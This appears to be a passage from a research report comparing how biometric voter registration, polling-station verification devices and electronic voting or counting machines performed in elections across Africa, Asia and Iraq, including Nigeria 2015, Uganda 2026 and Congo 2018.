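Comparing Bangladesh with Somaliland suggests that the choice of biometric was not decisive, since Bangladesh succeeded with fingerprints, which had failed in Somaliland. Bangladesh also gave people identity cards, so a free card does not have to ruin a registration drive. The time available seems more important. Somaliland's first roll went from a decision in February 2008 to mass registration that October, and political deadlock took up much of that period. Its second roll came more than a year after a field test, and Bangladesh had almost two years without an election.

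The cases also differed in who could interfere. In 2008, Somaliland's parties and clans controlled much of what happened at the registration table, and nobody was prosecuted for cheating. By 2016 the parties had agreed on the method and mostly sent agents to watch. Bangladesh's parties had little say under emergency rule, which another commission could not, and should not, try to reproduce. Time, method and politics all changed together in Somaliland, so two successes and one failure cannot show how much each contributed.

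### The other rolls

The evidence for the remaining rolls is weaker. Most of the verdicts below are based on election calendars and the commissions' own totals, which show whether a roll was ready but not whether the kits worked or how many false entries remained.

Côte d'Ivoire needed a voter roll to end a civil war that was partly about who counted as Ivorian. According to Piccolino's *Infrastructural state capacity for democratization*, data collection was planned for 45 days from September 2008 but took nine months. All the parties eventually accepted the list, though Piccolino considers it problematic in several respects. The main dispute was over citizenship, which deduplication does not check.

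Three more rolls count as delivery failures. Nigeria moved its 2011 elections from January to April to make time for registration, which cost about 87 billion naira (over 550 million US dollars). The commission registered 73.5 million people and reported about 870,000 duplicates, or 1.2 per cent. Afolabi (2020), in *Biometric Technologies, Electoral Fraud and the Management of Elections*, concludes that the computerised roll made Nigerian elections more credible, but relies on earlier literature and surveys instead of an audit. Benin postponed its 2011 presidential election twice, by a total of two weeks, amid complaints that the new roll had left people out. Kenya cancelled its first tender for registration kits and did not start registering voters until November 2012, months late, for an election in March 2013.

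Bolivia registered about five million people in eleven weeks in 2009, and Ghana registered about 14 million in six weeks in 2012, both in time for their elections. Piccolino credits Ghana's electoral administration more than its equipment with overcoming the parties' mistrust. Zimbabwe also held its 2018 election on schedule, despite the opposition's complaints about the new roll.

Evrensel (2010), in *Voter Registration in Africa*, states that in Zambia's first attempt, the biometric system failed to enrol voters in the database. Without those records, the commission could not have used the system as planned.

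| Roll | People registered | Technical test | Delivery test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somaliland 2008–10 | 1.38 million, cut to 1.07 million | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Somaliland 2016 | 873,331 | Pass | Borderline pass | Pass |
| Bangladesh 2007–08 | About 81 million | Unclear | Pass | Pass |
| Bolivia 2009 | About 5 million | Unclear | Pass | Unclear |
| Côte d'Ivoire 2008–10 | About 6.4 million, cut to 5.7 million | Unclear | Fail | Unclear |
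| Benin 2011 | About 3.5 million | Unclear | Fail | Unclear |
| Nigeria 2011 | 73.5 million | Unclear | Fail | Unclear |
| Ghana 2012 | About 14 million | Unclear | Pass | Unclear |
| Kenya 2012–13 | About 14.3 million | Unclear | Fail | Unclear |
| Zimbabwe 2018 | About 5.7 million | Unclear | Pass | Unclear |
| Zambia, first biometric roll | Not known | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

Six of the eleven rolls fail on delivery. Only two have a clear result on whether they served their purpose. Both did, but two cases are far too few to estimate a rate. The rolls that outsiders assess may also be unusual.

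### Real voters removed from the roll

Critics of strict deduplication argue that it removes real voters along with false ones, and Somaliland offers direct evidence of this. *Vote for Peace II* records that 94,881 entries had no fingerprint and a photograph that the software could not read. The old commission disqualified all of them for that reason. The new one looked at each photograph and restored almost 80,000 entries. The other 14,000 or so had pictures of things like blank walls. Some of the restored entries may have been duplicates, since the reviewers could not match them against other entries either.

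Checks other than fingerprint matching have led to larger exclusions. In October 2009, Côte d'Ivoire's commission could not confirm the citizenship of about a million people it had registered, because it did not find them in the old state records. Several hundred thousand later got onto the final list. Bolivia's electoral court flagged about 400,000 people over problems with their birth records, then allowed most of them to vote. In both countries, the people at risk were those the state had documented badly. In Côte d'Ivoire, many were northerners whose citizenship politicians had been questioning for years.

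Some people are missing from biometric rolls because they were never registered. The EU's 2012 audit in Mali estimated that the biometric civil register, the source for the voter roll, had missed 1.17 million adults, or 15 per cent. The share missed ranged from 5 per cent in Timbuktu to 24 per cent in Koulikoro. Evrensel notes that a shortage of registration kits can make this worse, because having few registration centres means long journeys, which keep away women and people with disabilities in particular.

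The objection is therefore strongest against automatic removal. A commission can instead have people check each match, and publish the proposed deletions early enough for voters to appeal, but commissions running late do not have the staff or time. Auditors also do not always look for wrongly removed voters. In a 2009 survey that Wally and McDermott reproduce, 91 per cent of database evaluations tested for duplicates and 47 per cent tested for missing voters.

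## Device logs and observer samples from polling stations

A clean voter roll prevents impersonation only if officials check voters against it on polling day. Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda have held national elections in which officers had to verify voters' fingerprints or faces by machine before giving them a ballot. Afghanistan's devices only captured voters' fingerprints and photographs, which the commission compared centrally afterwards to find duplicates. The evidence on how well these systems worked comes mainly from the devices' records and from observers at polling stations.

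### What logs and observers miss

A verification device typically records each voter it processes and whether the fingerprint matched. A commission that collects these records has data on millions of checks, far more than observers could watch. But voters whom an officer let through without the machine don't appear in its log. A station whose device never started, or never sent in its data, looks the same in the data as a station where nobody voted. The log also doesn't show why a match failed. The voter may have had worn fingerprints, or the officer may have skipped the scan to shorten the queue. The commission that bought the devices usually decides which records to publish.

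Observers can see what happens when a device fails, including whether the officer turns people away or uses the paper list. A group that picks its stations at random can estimate the national breakdown rate. Many international missions instead send a few dozen teams to towns they can reach by car, so their findings have no calculable margin of error. A team that stays half an hour will also miss any failure after it leaves. Observers use the word "failure" for anything from a ten-minute interruption to a whole day on paper. A randomised study of Ghana's 2012 election found fewer breakdowns at stations with an observer, so observers may also affect the breakdown rate they are trying to measure.

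### Nigeria's card-reader log, 2015

Nigeria's Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) first used biometric card readers in a national election on 28 March 2015. Each voter had a plastic card with a chip. The reader checked that the card was genuine and belonged to that polling unit, then compared the voter's fingerprint with the one stored on the chip. If the prints did not match, the officer could fill in an incident form and accept the voter on the card alone. The readers did not recognise some voters' fingerprints, including President Goodluck Jonathan's.

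INEC later published totals from the readers in its *Smart Card Reader Accreditation Backend Transmission System*. The log contains 23,643,479 accreditations (the Nigerian term for voter checks) from 98,489 polling units. The fingerprint matched for 10.3 million voters (43 per cent), and the other 13.4 million (57 per cent) were accredited on the card alone.

All 23.6 million entries are successful card readings. In each case the machine confirmed that someone had brought a valid card to the right place, which a paper list could not do, so anyone who wanted to invent voters at those units would have needed real cards. But a valid card doesn't prove that the person holding it is its owner. A party agent who had bought or stolen 200 cards could have had each of them accepted on an incident form, even though INEC had added the fingerprint check to prevent this.

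Worn fingers explain only part of the 57 per cent failure rate. The match rate was 33 per cent for people in farming and fishing and 31 per cent for housewives, compared with 54 per cent for civil servants, so manual work probably mattered. But only half of students matched, and most of them presumably had good fingerprints. The differences between states are also too large for occupation to explain. The match rate was 17.5 per cent in Kano and 75.4 per cent in Lagos, both far outside the range for occupations. Officers must also have used the readers differently from place to place. One known mistake was leaving the protective film on the scanner.

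The log also shows fewer voters than the official count, with about 80 per cent of the 29,432,083 votes INEC declared. Much of the gap could have arisen without wrongdoing, because the log covers only 98,489 polling units, about 82 per cent of the just under 120,000 Nigeria had at the time. If the missing units were of average size, they would account for most of the missing voters.

However, the gap varied widely between states. In Lagos the log has 1.39 million accreditations, against about 1.5 million declared votes. In Rivers, an oil-producing state in the south, it has 312,000 against almost 1.6 million, about 95 per cent of them for Jonathan. Four-fifths of the voters in Rivers may have gone to units where the reader broke down or never sent its data. Or officers may have left the readers switched off and written in the votes. The log is consistent with both explanations, but investigators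 can use it to decide where to start.

INEC's state figures are enough to settle the technical test, even without data for each unit. As defined earlier, a fingerprint reader counts as working unless it rejects most of the fingerprints at its site. In Kano, 288,644 voters' fingerprints matched. A working unit must have matched at least half its voters, so Kano's working units had at most 577,288 voters between them. At least 1.07 million of the state's 1.65 million recorded voters therefore went to units where most people did not match. The same calculation for every state gives a national minimum of about five million, or 21 per cent of all voters in the log, which is more than twice what the test allows. The test uses a share of sites rather than voters, but the result would change only if unit sizes differed greatly.

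Nigeria 2015 also fails the delivery test, because INEC planned a biometric check and officers accepted more than half the voters without one, under the fallback procedure. The system would pass if it were defined as a card check with an optional fingerprint scan, but that was not INEC's plan.

The purpose test is harder to apply. The number of votes declared fell from about 39.5 million in the 2011 presidential election to 29.4 million in 2015. Many people credited the readers with stopping officials from inventing voters, and the readers may well have prevented some of this. But Boko Haram's insurgency had also driven many people from their homes in the north-east, and millions of voters had not collected their cards. The result is unclear because turnout can't be used to measure fraud unless these other causes can be separated out.

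### Uganda's general election, January 2026

Uganda bought far more equipment per polling station than Nigeria had. It paid 268 billion shillings for 109,142 kits, according to The Observer, or a little under 700 US dollars each. With two kits for each of 50,739 stations, it had about 7,700 spares. Joel Ssenyonyi, the leader of the opposition in parliament, put the full cost at nearly 400 billion shillings, including staff, training and machine-readable codes on the ballots, according to Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to present statement on failure of voter verification machines* (2026).

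The legal basis for the kits came only 22 days before the vote, in the Government of Uganda's *Electoral Commission (Adoption and Manner of Use of Biometric Voter Verification System)* (2025), dated 24 December. These regulations made the kits compulsory at every station. If a voter's fingerprint did not match, the officer had to try the camera. Officers also had to scan the code on each ballot before voting began and again before the count, and to photograph the signed results form. An officer who did not use the kit as instructed faced a fine of up to 120,000 shillings (about 34 dollars) or three months in prison. The regulations contained no procedure for a kit that would not start.

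Polling was due to open at 7 a.m. on 15 January. At one station in the capital, Kampala, a polling assistant told the queue that nobody could vote until the Electoral Commission sent a code to activate the machines. According to The Observer, 17 stations in neighbouring Wakiso district received none of their 34 kits. Most stations received the commission's order to use the paper register between about 9.30 and 10 a.m., but some presiding officers never received it and kept their stations closed for longer.

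Two groups of foreign observers give the best idea of the scale. The AU–COMESA–IGAD Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026), issued jointly by the African Union and two regional blocs, covers 488 stations. At most of them, no kits were working, and stations opened three hours late on average. Where the kits worked, queues moved more slowly than those using the paper register. The Eastern Africa Standby Force's *Preliminary Statement* (2026), from a regional security organisation, also reports that the kits failed at most of the 113 stations its teams visited. KT Press (2026) reports that observers from the East African Community found many stations opening up to three hours late, partly because kits failed.

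None of these missions describes its stations as a random sample, and the Standby Force's teams worked mainly in and around cities. The kits may have done better in the countryside. Kabayo (2026) reports in *UHRC audit of 2026 polls reveals logistical gaps, technology failures* that the Uganda Human Rights Commission, a state body, found the kits working at only a limited number of the stations it visited, but four of the seven districts it named as exceptions are in Karamoja, a remote region in the north-east.

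Even so, sampling bias cannot explain enough of the failures for the kits to pass the technical test. To pass, they could have failed at no more than about 5,000 stations nationwide. At that rate, a random sample of 601 stations (the two missions' combined total) would have included about 60 failures, but the missions found more than 300. Uganda 2026 therefore fails the technical test, and it also fails the delivery test because the commission told officers across the country to go back to paper.

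The result of the purpose test is unclear, since nobody has a count of multiple voting to compare with the previous election. But the kits cannot have prevented much of it at stations where they never started. Those stations also had no ballot scans or photographs of results forms, which might have exposed ballot stuffing. Turnout fell to 52.5 per cent from 59.4 per cent in 2021. The delay may have contributed, since stations lost three hours and stayed open only one hour longer. Other possible reasons are the government's shutdown of the internet two days earlier and the widespread fear of the security forces that the observers reported.

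### Why Uganda's kits did not start

The most detailed explanation is that the officers who were supposed to run the kits could not log in. Each kit works only for two named officers. According to *Museveni blames EC over voter verificaation kit failure, orders probe* (Etukuri and Karugaba, 2026), an election official at President Museveni's polling station said that the district sends the officers' identity details to the commission's headquarters, where technicians assign the officers to a kit. Recruitment began on 22 December and training on 2 January. With two officers at each station, headquarters had to enter the details of about 100,000 people in under four weeks, over Christmas and the New Year.

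A week after the vote, anonymous sources speaking on the commission's behalf gave the Nile Post a similar account, which allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) carried. They blamed late deployment of trained operators and late delivery of access codes, and said the machines had worked in 16 districts without technical faults. Uganda has well over a hundred districts, so that is a small share even if the claim is true. The sources also had an interest in protecting the equipment's reputation, since the commission intends to use it for several more elections. But the Eastern Africa Standby Force independently found that presiding officers could not log in because the system could not verify their credentials. That finding is consistent with the sources' account, as is the case of the polling assistant waiting for a code.

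Other officials described the problem differently. Simon Byabakama, the commission's chairperson, said kits had failed in every part of the country for technical reasons that were still under investigation (Etukuri and Karugaba, 2026, *EC chief Byabakama speaks out on voter verification machine glitch*). Chris Baryomunsi, the technology minister, told parliament that the fault was in the software and that technicians had since fixed it. The Standard's *Technical hitches and delays mar Uganda polls* reports that some people suspected the internet shutdown. The shutdown could also explain a login failure if the kits needed a connection to confirm who was using them, but it is unclear from the official accounts whether they did.

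The commission's supporters stress that the failure was administrative. That may matter to a future buyer, because a late list of operators is cheaper to prevent than a bad scanner. But the technical test is whether the equipment did its task where it was deployed, and a kit that nobody can unlock fails that test whatever the reason.

Both sides alleged sabotage. Museveni said some people at the commission had not wanted the machines to work, and that some operators' details were still being entered at 9 a.m. on polling day. Robert Kasibante, who ran against him, also alleged sabotage, and another candidate, Nandala Mafabi, called for the chairperson's arrest and an audit of the money. Good evidence shows that data arrived late, but not that anyone delayed it on purpose. A plot to help one side would probably have targeted the other side's strongholds, but Biometric Update cites reports of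 disruption in both government and opposition areas. This does not rule out sabotage, because someone who wanted to stuff ballots everywhere would gain from a national failure. Still, a 22-day-old rulebook and a rushed recruitment drive seem enough to explain what happened.

A week later, the commission used only paper registers for the district elections on 22 January, citing the earlier problems (Plus News, 2026), even though the Nile Post's sources had just promised that the machines would be back. An election official told Sanyu FM that no kits had been provided (*EC Abandons Biometric Machines In LCV Elections*). The kits returned for municipal elections on 27 January, when an incumbent mayor in Kampala praised them to New Vision (2026). However, when two Plus News reporters went to vote in a local round, one had his fingerprint and ballots scanned, while the other received three ballot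 papers without any machine check. Officials did not explain why. Baryomunsi's statement that the kits worked effectively in the later rounds is therefore true of some stations at most.

Museveni ordered an investigation on polling day, and Byabakama promised a thorough one. Norbert Mao, the justice minister, called the failure "a scandal" and said an investigation had already begun, according to The Independent's *Uganda* (2026). Two weeks later the deputy speaker of parliament directed the justice minister to report on it. None of this appears to have led to a published finding. In July the commission began a nationwide review of the election. In allAfrica's account, its deputy chairperson discussed voter education and the declaration of results but gave no cause for the kits' failure.

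A court might have forced the release of the records. Kasibante petitioned the Supreme Court to overturn the presidential result, partly over the kits' reliability, but withdrew before the hearing. According to Nexus Media's *Supreme Court Dismisses 2026 Presidential Petition After Kasibante Withdraws Case* (2026), he told the court that a forensic audit of the verification data, servers and results forms would cost about 18.5 billion shillings. That is about 7 per cent of what the kits cost, but far too much for a minor candidate. The kits' logs would show when each machine first accepted a login, which could probably settle most of the argument about late credentials.

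### The other elections in the five countries

In Ghana's first biometric election, in 2012, verification devices broke down at about a fifth of the stations in the randomised study. Nobody could vote without verification, so voting at some stations continued into a second day. Ghana used verification devices again in 2016, 2020 and 2024, with new equipment from 2020 that could also recognise faces. Those three elections went ahead without a widespread return to paper, so they pass on delivery. This suggests that most devices worked, but it does not establish the 90 per cent that the technical test requires.

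Kenya's identification devices failed at about half or more of the polling stations in March 2013. Batteries ran out in schools without electricity, and some officers lacked the passwords to start their machines, much as in Uganda in 2026. Officers fell back on printed registers. For August 2017 the electoral commission bought tablets to identify voters and send in results. Identification went far better, and the dispute that followed was mainly about results transmission. In 2022 the commission reported complete failures at a little over 200 of about 46,000 stations, or roughly 0.5 per cent. This self-reported figure excludes devices that worked badly or recovered, but the true rate could be many times higher and still pass.

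Nigeria used the card readers again in 2019. INEC postponed that election by a week, hours before polls were due to open, because it had not delivered ballots and other materials in time. The readers did not cause the delay, though INEC had to reset them for the new date. For 2023 it replaced them with the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), a tablet that checks fingerprints and faces. In a report quoted by Biometric Update, an observer group blamed the failure of "some" BVAS devices partly on too little testing and training, and recommended an offline backup. INEC did not abandon biometric checks on election day, so accreditation is a borderline pass on delivery, but "some" is too vague to support a verdict on the technical test.

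The evidence on Uganda's earlier elections is thin. The losing candidate in 2016 complained of unreliable verification machines in his petition to the Supreme Court of Uganda, but that is only an allegation. Etukuri and Karugaba say the verification kits failed in 2021 and paralysed voting in most of the country's stations, and Ssenyonyi also says they did not work that year. But a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, apparently from the same election, describes kits failing at "a number of" the stations its reporters visited, and the commission's spokesperson admitted only that some had malfunctioned. The kits may well have failed both tests in 2021, but none of these sources gives a count.

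Afghanistan's election commission introduced biometric devices only weeks before the parliamentary election of October 2018. The voter roll contained no biometric data, so the devices could not check voters' identities against it. Many stations opened late because staff or equipment were missing or officers could not work the machines, and voting went into a second day at about 400 centres. The commission had said it would reject votes without biometric records, then changed its mind. It enforced that rule in the presidential election of September 2019 and counted about 1.8 million votes.

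The 2019 devices created a new kind of dispute because they put a time on each voter's record, and about 100,000 votes had times outside polling hours. Candidates argued for months over whether these showed fraud or badly set clocks. The final result came in February 2020, almost five months after the vote. The system fails on delivery because the commission could not process the records on schedule, though the devices may have worked better at the polling stations than in 2018.

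| Election | Reported failures | Technical test | Delivery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana 2012 | Breakdowns at about a fifth of sampled stations | Fail | Fail |
| Ghana 2016 | No widespread return to paper | Unclear | Pass |
| Ghana 2020 | No widespread return to paper | Unclear | Pass |
| Ghana 2024 | No widespread return to paper | Unclear | Pass |
| Kenya 2013 | Around half of stations or more | Fail | Fail |
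| Kenya 2017 | No widespread return to paper | Unclear | Pass |
| Kenya 2022 | About 0.5% of stations | Pass | Pass |
| Nigeria 2015 | No fingerprint match for 57% of logged voters | Fail | Fail |
| Nigeria 2019 | No clear rate | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nigeria 2023 | "Some" devices | Unclear | Borderline pass |
| Uganda 2016 | Allegations only | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uganda 2021 | Accounts conflict | Unclear | Unclear |
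| Uganda 2026 | Most observed stations | Fail | Fail |
| Afghanistan 2018 | Second day of voting at about 400 centres | Unclear | Fail |
| Afghanistan 2019 | Months of dispute over device records | Unclear | Fail |

The result of the purpose test is unclear for all 15 elections. Passing requires an estimate of impersonation, double voting or ballot stuffing from before the devices were introduced, and such estimates seldom exist for paper-based elections.

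### Whether repeat use brings improvement

Four of the five countries failed the delivery test the first time they used the devices nationally, and the result for the fifth, Uganda in 2016, is unclear. Of the ten later elections, six passed, two failed and two are unclear. The improvement was largest in Kenya, where the share of stations with failed devices fell from around half to about one in 200. Kenya is a fragile state and Ghana is not, but their results changed in much the same way over time, so in these two countries at least, experience seems to have mattered more than fragility.

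The cause of the improvement is less clear. Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria all replaced their first devices, so staff gained practice at the same time as the equipment improved. Facial recognition helped voters with worn fingerprints, and would have raised the success rate even if staff had learned nothing. Some improvement was also likely after such bad starts, because unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The failure rates cannot be compared directly, because Nigeria's 57 per cent is a share of voters who did not match, while Kenya's 0.5 per cent is a share of stations where the device stopped working altogether.

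Uganda is the exception, since its worst documented failure came the third time it used biometric verification. But most of the important parts of the 2026 system were new, including the kits, the regulations and many of the operators, so the commission had almost no experience with it despite ten years of biometric verification. The AU–COMESA–IGAD mission recommended a robust test run before polling day, and a full rehearsal in which every officer logged in to an assigned kit would probably have exposed the missing credentials. A country that buys new devices shortly before an election should therefore expect results closer to those of first-time users than to Kenya's in 2022, even if it has checked fingerprints in many earlier elections.

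## Recounts and audits of electronic voting and counting machines

After an officer issues a ballot, other machines may record or count the vote. These machines break down in much the same ways as fingerprint readers, but where there is a paper record, people can recount the votes and check whether the machine was right.

### What a recount can establish

Some voting machines store votes only in memory. In Namibia, a voter pressed a button beside a candidate's name, and the machine added one to that candidate's total. A recount on such a machine only displays the same total again, so if the software gave every tenth vote to the wrong candidate, the recount would repeat the error. Officials can compare the number of votes with the number of people who signed the voter list, and can test spare machines by casting votes they have written down, but neither method checks whether the votes cast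 in the election went to the right candidates.

Other machines, such as those used in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, print a ballot after the voter chooses on a touchscreen, and the voter puts it in a box. Counting the papers checks the machine's total, provided voters read what it printed. If most don't, they may not notice a machine misprinting one ballot in fifty, and a recount would then confirm the wrong votes.

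A scanner reads ballots that voters have marked by hand, as in the Philippines and Iraq. A recount is most informative with this system because voters mark the paper themselves, without software. But it will include any ballots that someone stuffed into the box, and it cannot verify the machine count if someone has swapped or burned the papers since the vote.

Recounting every vote is slow, so some countries audit a random sample. Suppose five million people vote at 10,000 stations, 500 at each, and the winner leads by one percentage point, or 50,000 votes. Moving 250 votes from one candidate to the other at a station changes the margin by 500, so a cheat would need to rig 100 stations to create that lead. If auditors hand-count 300 stations picked at random, each rigged station has a 97 per cent chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all 100 is about 5 per cent. But if the lead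 is only 5,000 votes, ten rigged stations are enough, and the same audit would miss all ten about 74 per cent of the time. An audit of fixed size is therefore better evidence for a clear win than for a close one.

### Ballot scanners in the Philippines, 2010–2025

The Philippines has used scanners in six national elections. The first, in May 2010, nearly went wrong when tests a week before the vote showed scanners misreading ballots because their memory cards had the wrong settings. The election commission replaced about 76,000 cards in a few days. Since then it has reported faults in only a small share of machines, such as 961 of roughly 85,000 in 2019 and about 1,900 of 106,000 in 2022. The country changed its machines for 2025, and the EU Election Observation Mission found that the commission deployed the new ones on time.

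The law requires a hand count in at least one randomly chosen precinct in each congressional district. The audits have found these rates of agreement between the scanners and the hand count:

| Election | Votes in agreement | Roughly one difference in |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 99.6% | 250 votes |
| 2013 | 99.9747% | 4,000 votes |
| 2016 | About 99.9% | 1,000 votes |
| 2019 | 99.9953% | 21,000 votes |
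| 2022 | 99.94% | 1,700 votes |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 99.997% | 33,000 votes |

The 2010 figure comes from *Philippines*, a report by the American National Democratic Institute (NDI), which adds that the commission's specification required 99.995 per cent accuracy. Only the 2019 and 2025 scanners met that standard. The 2013 figure comes from *Manual audit shows PCOS count 99.97% accurate* (Flores, 2013), and the 2025 figure from *Midterm poll audit* (Aning, 2025), when teams had checked 723 of 763 precincts. The broadcaster GMA Integrated News gives the 2022 figure and quotes the commission's chairman as saying that accuracy was 99.9 per cent in every audit since 2010, although the 2010 figure was slightly lower.

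Even one difference in 250 votes would rarely change a national result if the errors affected all candidates alike. The weaknesses of the audits matter more than the exact error rate. According to NDI, the 2010 audit was late, its sample was biased, and independent observers could not watch in most places. In 2019 the teams audited 711 of the 715 precincts selected. Cu (2019) reports that one of the missing four had too many ballots, one had ballots missing, and in one all the ballots were torn in half. Tampering was most likely in these precincts, so leaving them out makes the average accuracy look better than it should. A sample of a few hundred precincts is also enough to check a Senate race but almost useless for checking a close mayoral race, which may have only one audited precinct or none.

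Audits can also expose a bad setting. Scanners count an oval as marked only if enough of it is filled, and in 2025 the threshold was 15 per cent, down from 25 per cent in 2022. PressOne.PH's *Election watchdog touts historic accuracy, flags ballot issues in 2025 polls* reports that a church-backed watchdog found smudges from thumbs and ink registering as votes. A smudge in the wrong oval can make the voter appear to have chosen too many candidates, which cancels their vote in that race. As with fingerprint matching, a higher threshold would remove these errors but miss more faint marks.

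The Philippines passes all three tests in all six elections, if we judge by speed whether the machines served their purpose. Hand counting used to take weeks and gave local bosses time to alter the totals. In 2007 the election commission declared the last of twelve Senate winners two months after the vote. Since 2013 it has declared all twelve within ten days. The presidential result took 45 days in 2004 and 30 days in 2010.

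### Iraq's recount of 2018 and its later elections

Iraq first used ballot scanners nationwide in the election of 12 May 2018. Several parties alleged fraud, and the prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, said an official inquiry had found serious violations and that nobody had tested the machines properly. On 6 June parliament ordered a full hand recount and put judges in charge of the election commission. Four days later a fire broke out in a warehouse that held ballot boxes from half of Baghdad. The judges then limited the recount to stations that had drawn complaints. In August they announced that the recount had changed only a handful of seats and that the winning list had kept all 54 of its seats.

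The small change is fairly good evidence that the scanners added up correctly, because stations with complaints should be worse than average, but it is not evidence against ballot stuffing. Parliament's order also shows that a machine count settles little when the losers do not believe it. Iraq 2018 fails the delivery test because officials had to return to hand counting. It also fails the purpose test because the final result took about three months, compared with 19 days for the hand-counted election of 2014.

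For the October 2021 election, Iraq added a hand count of one random station in every polling centre, a far larger audit than the Philippine one. The first announcement left out results from more than 3,000 of some 55,000 stations, which staff counted afterwards in Baghdad. Recounts after complaints changed five of 329 seats. The commission used the system broadly as planned, so the system passes on delivery, but the final result took seven weeks. In November 2025 it took six days, so Iraq passes on both delivery and purpose at its third attempt. The technical test is unclear for all three elections because there is no reliable count of how many scanners broke down.

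### Machines without paper in Namibia and Bangladesh

In November 2014 Namibia became the first African country to vote nationwide on electronic machines, which it bought from India. Parliament had passed a law that allowed the machines only with a paper record of each vote. The minister responsible brought the law into force without that clause, and the machines had no printer. Queues were long, but mainly because of the separate fingerprint devices. The results came three days after the vote, compared with six days in 2009, when votes were counted by hand.

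The lack of a paper record from Namibia's voting machines drew little objection when the ruling party's candidate, Hage Geingob, won 87 per cent of the vote. In November 2019 he won 56 per cent, and the runner-up, Panduleni Itula, went to the Supreme Court. In February 2020 the court ruled that the minister had acted unconstitutionally and that Namibia could not go on using the machines without a paper trail. It let the result stand because Itula had not proved that the machines had affected it. Without a paper record, neither he nor Geingob could realistically have shown whether they had.

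Both elections pass the delivery test, because the court's decision came after the second, and both pass the speed test. It is unclear whether they pass the technical test, because observers saw some machines stop but nobody published a failure rate. Namibia went back to paper for its next national election, in November 2024, and ran out of ballots at many stations. It extended voting by three days, then announced the result three days after the last vote, as quickly as it had with the machines.

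Bangladesh used voting machines that kept no paper record in six of its 300 constituencies in December 2018, and bought about 150,000 of them. By early 2023, about 110,000 needed repair, the government would not pay for a new batch, and the opposition distrusted electronic voting. The election commission held the January 2024 election on paper.

### Congo's voting machines, 2018

The Democratic Republic of the Congo had a good reason to want voting machines in 2018. More than 15,000 people stood for parliament and almost 20,000 for provincial assemblies, so a paper ballot listing all the candidates in a big constituency was as long as a newspaper. Election commission officials also hoped the machines would cut costs and produce more reliable results than in 2011.

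The Carter Center's *Democratic Republic of the Congo 2018 Harmonized Presidential, Parliamentary and Provincial Elections* describes how the voting machines were used. The voter fed a blank paper into the machine, touched the candidates' pictures and got the paper back with the choices printed on it. After the polls closed, the machine printed its own totals, but officials had to count the papers by hand, and the hand count was the legal result. If the two differed, staff at one of 179 local centres could investigate and change the official figure.

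One of the machines broke down during a demonstration to members of parliament, as Acheampong notes. Then, ten days before the scheduled vote, a warehouse fire destroyed most of the machines for the capital, Kinshasa, according to NPR's *Congolese hold their breath wondering if presidential election will be credible*. The commission postponed the election by a week, to 30 December.

The best evidence about breakdowns comes from the Catholic bishops' observer mission, which had 40,000 people at voting centres across the country. Justice et Paix Congo/CENCO's *Déclaration préliminaire* (2019) states that 23 per cent of reports mentioned a breakdown that interrupted voting, usually for a few minutes, and 6 per cent mentioned one of more than an hour. Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo* (2019) cites a finding by another observer network, Symocel, that 18 per cent of stations had machine problems,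 though the Carter Center takes that figure to be the share of interruptions that lasted over half an hour. A machine that restarts after ten minutes has still done its task, so Congo 2018 is a borderline pass on the technical test, though it would fail if any interruption counted as a failure.

The machines also seem to have counted correctly at most stations. The bishops' observers found that the machine and hand counts agreed in 92 per cent of reports and differed in 7 per cent. Symocel found differences at 11 per cent of stations. Neither group recorded how large the differences were, so they could have been a vote or two at each station or many more.

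On 10 January 2019 the commission announced that Félix Tshisekedi had won the presidency with 38.6 per cent of the vote, ahead of Martin Fayulu with 34.8 per cent. Six days later Congo Research Group's *Who Really Won the Congolese Elections?* (2019) published two leaks that contradicted this result. The first was a file from the commission's central database with 86 per cent of the votes, in which Fayulu had 59.4 per cent and Tshisekedi 19.0. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian describes the file as the tallies of 62,716 voting machines. The second was the bishops' own count, in which their observers found 57.4 per cent for Fayulu in a random sample of 7,886 stations.

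The file reached journalists partly through Fayulu's supporters, so it needed checking. The Congo Research Group and its media partners compared it with a larger, less representative tally by the bishops, which covered about 43 per cent of the vote, and found correlations of at least 0.976 across the provinces for each leading candidate. They also added up observers' figures from more than 200 stations at 15 polling sites, and the totals for all 15 sites matched the file. A forger would have had to invent 49,000 rows in a few weeks, using a list of polling sites that the commission finalised only on 12 December, and guess the Church's results.

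Sampling error cannot explain the gap either. Even if stations had differed from one another as much as mathematically possible, a random sample of 7,886 stations would be off by little more than one percentage point, and the official figure for Fayulu is more than 22 points below the bishops' estimate. The votes missing from the leaked file cannot explain the gap between the file and the official result. The file shows about 3 million votes for Tshisekedi and omits about 2.6 million votes. Even if all of those had gone to him, he would have had about 5.6 million, but the commission credited him with just over 7 million.

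The commission could have answered all this by publishing each station's results, as it had in 2011, but it never did. It also announced the result before the local centres had finished their work, and the government cut off the internet for 20 days. The Constitutional Court upheld Tshisekedi's victory.

The machines left three sets of evidence (the papers, the printed totals and the central file), and the commission announced a different result. Congo 2018 fails the delivery test because the vote was postponed. It also fails the purpose test, because results were no more reliable than before and came no faster. The commission announced the presidential result eleven days after both the paper-based vote in 2011 and the 2018 vote.

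### Congo's second election with the machines, 2023

For the election on 20 December 2023, the commission added 30,000 new machines and prepared to send results directly from the machines to Kinshasa. Politicians objected much less than before, but polling day went worse. The Carter Center's *General Elections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* reports technical problems at 24 of the 109 stations its teams visited, including flat batteries in machines that were supposed to run for 72 hours. Technicians went from room to room trying to start machines that the staff could not operate. A citizen observer group found that only 31 per cent of stations opened on time.

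These figures do not give a national breakdown rate. The Carter Center visited mostly urban stations and warns against generalising from them. About 24,000 observers from the joint Catholic and Protestant mission sent in 2,062 reports of machines not working, but nobody knows how many stations they covered or how long the faults lasted. The result on the technical test is therefore unclear, though a fail looks more likely than a pass. The election clearly failed the delivery test, because the law requires voting to finish in one day and in some places it went on until 27 December. Late voter lists and other materials were as much to blame as the machines.

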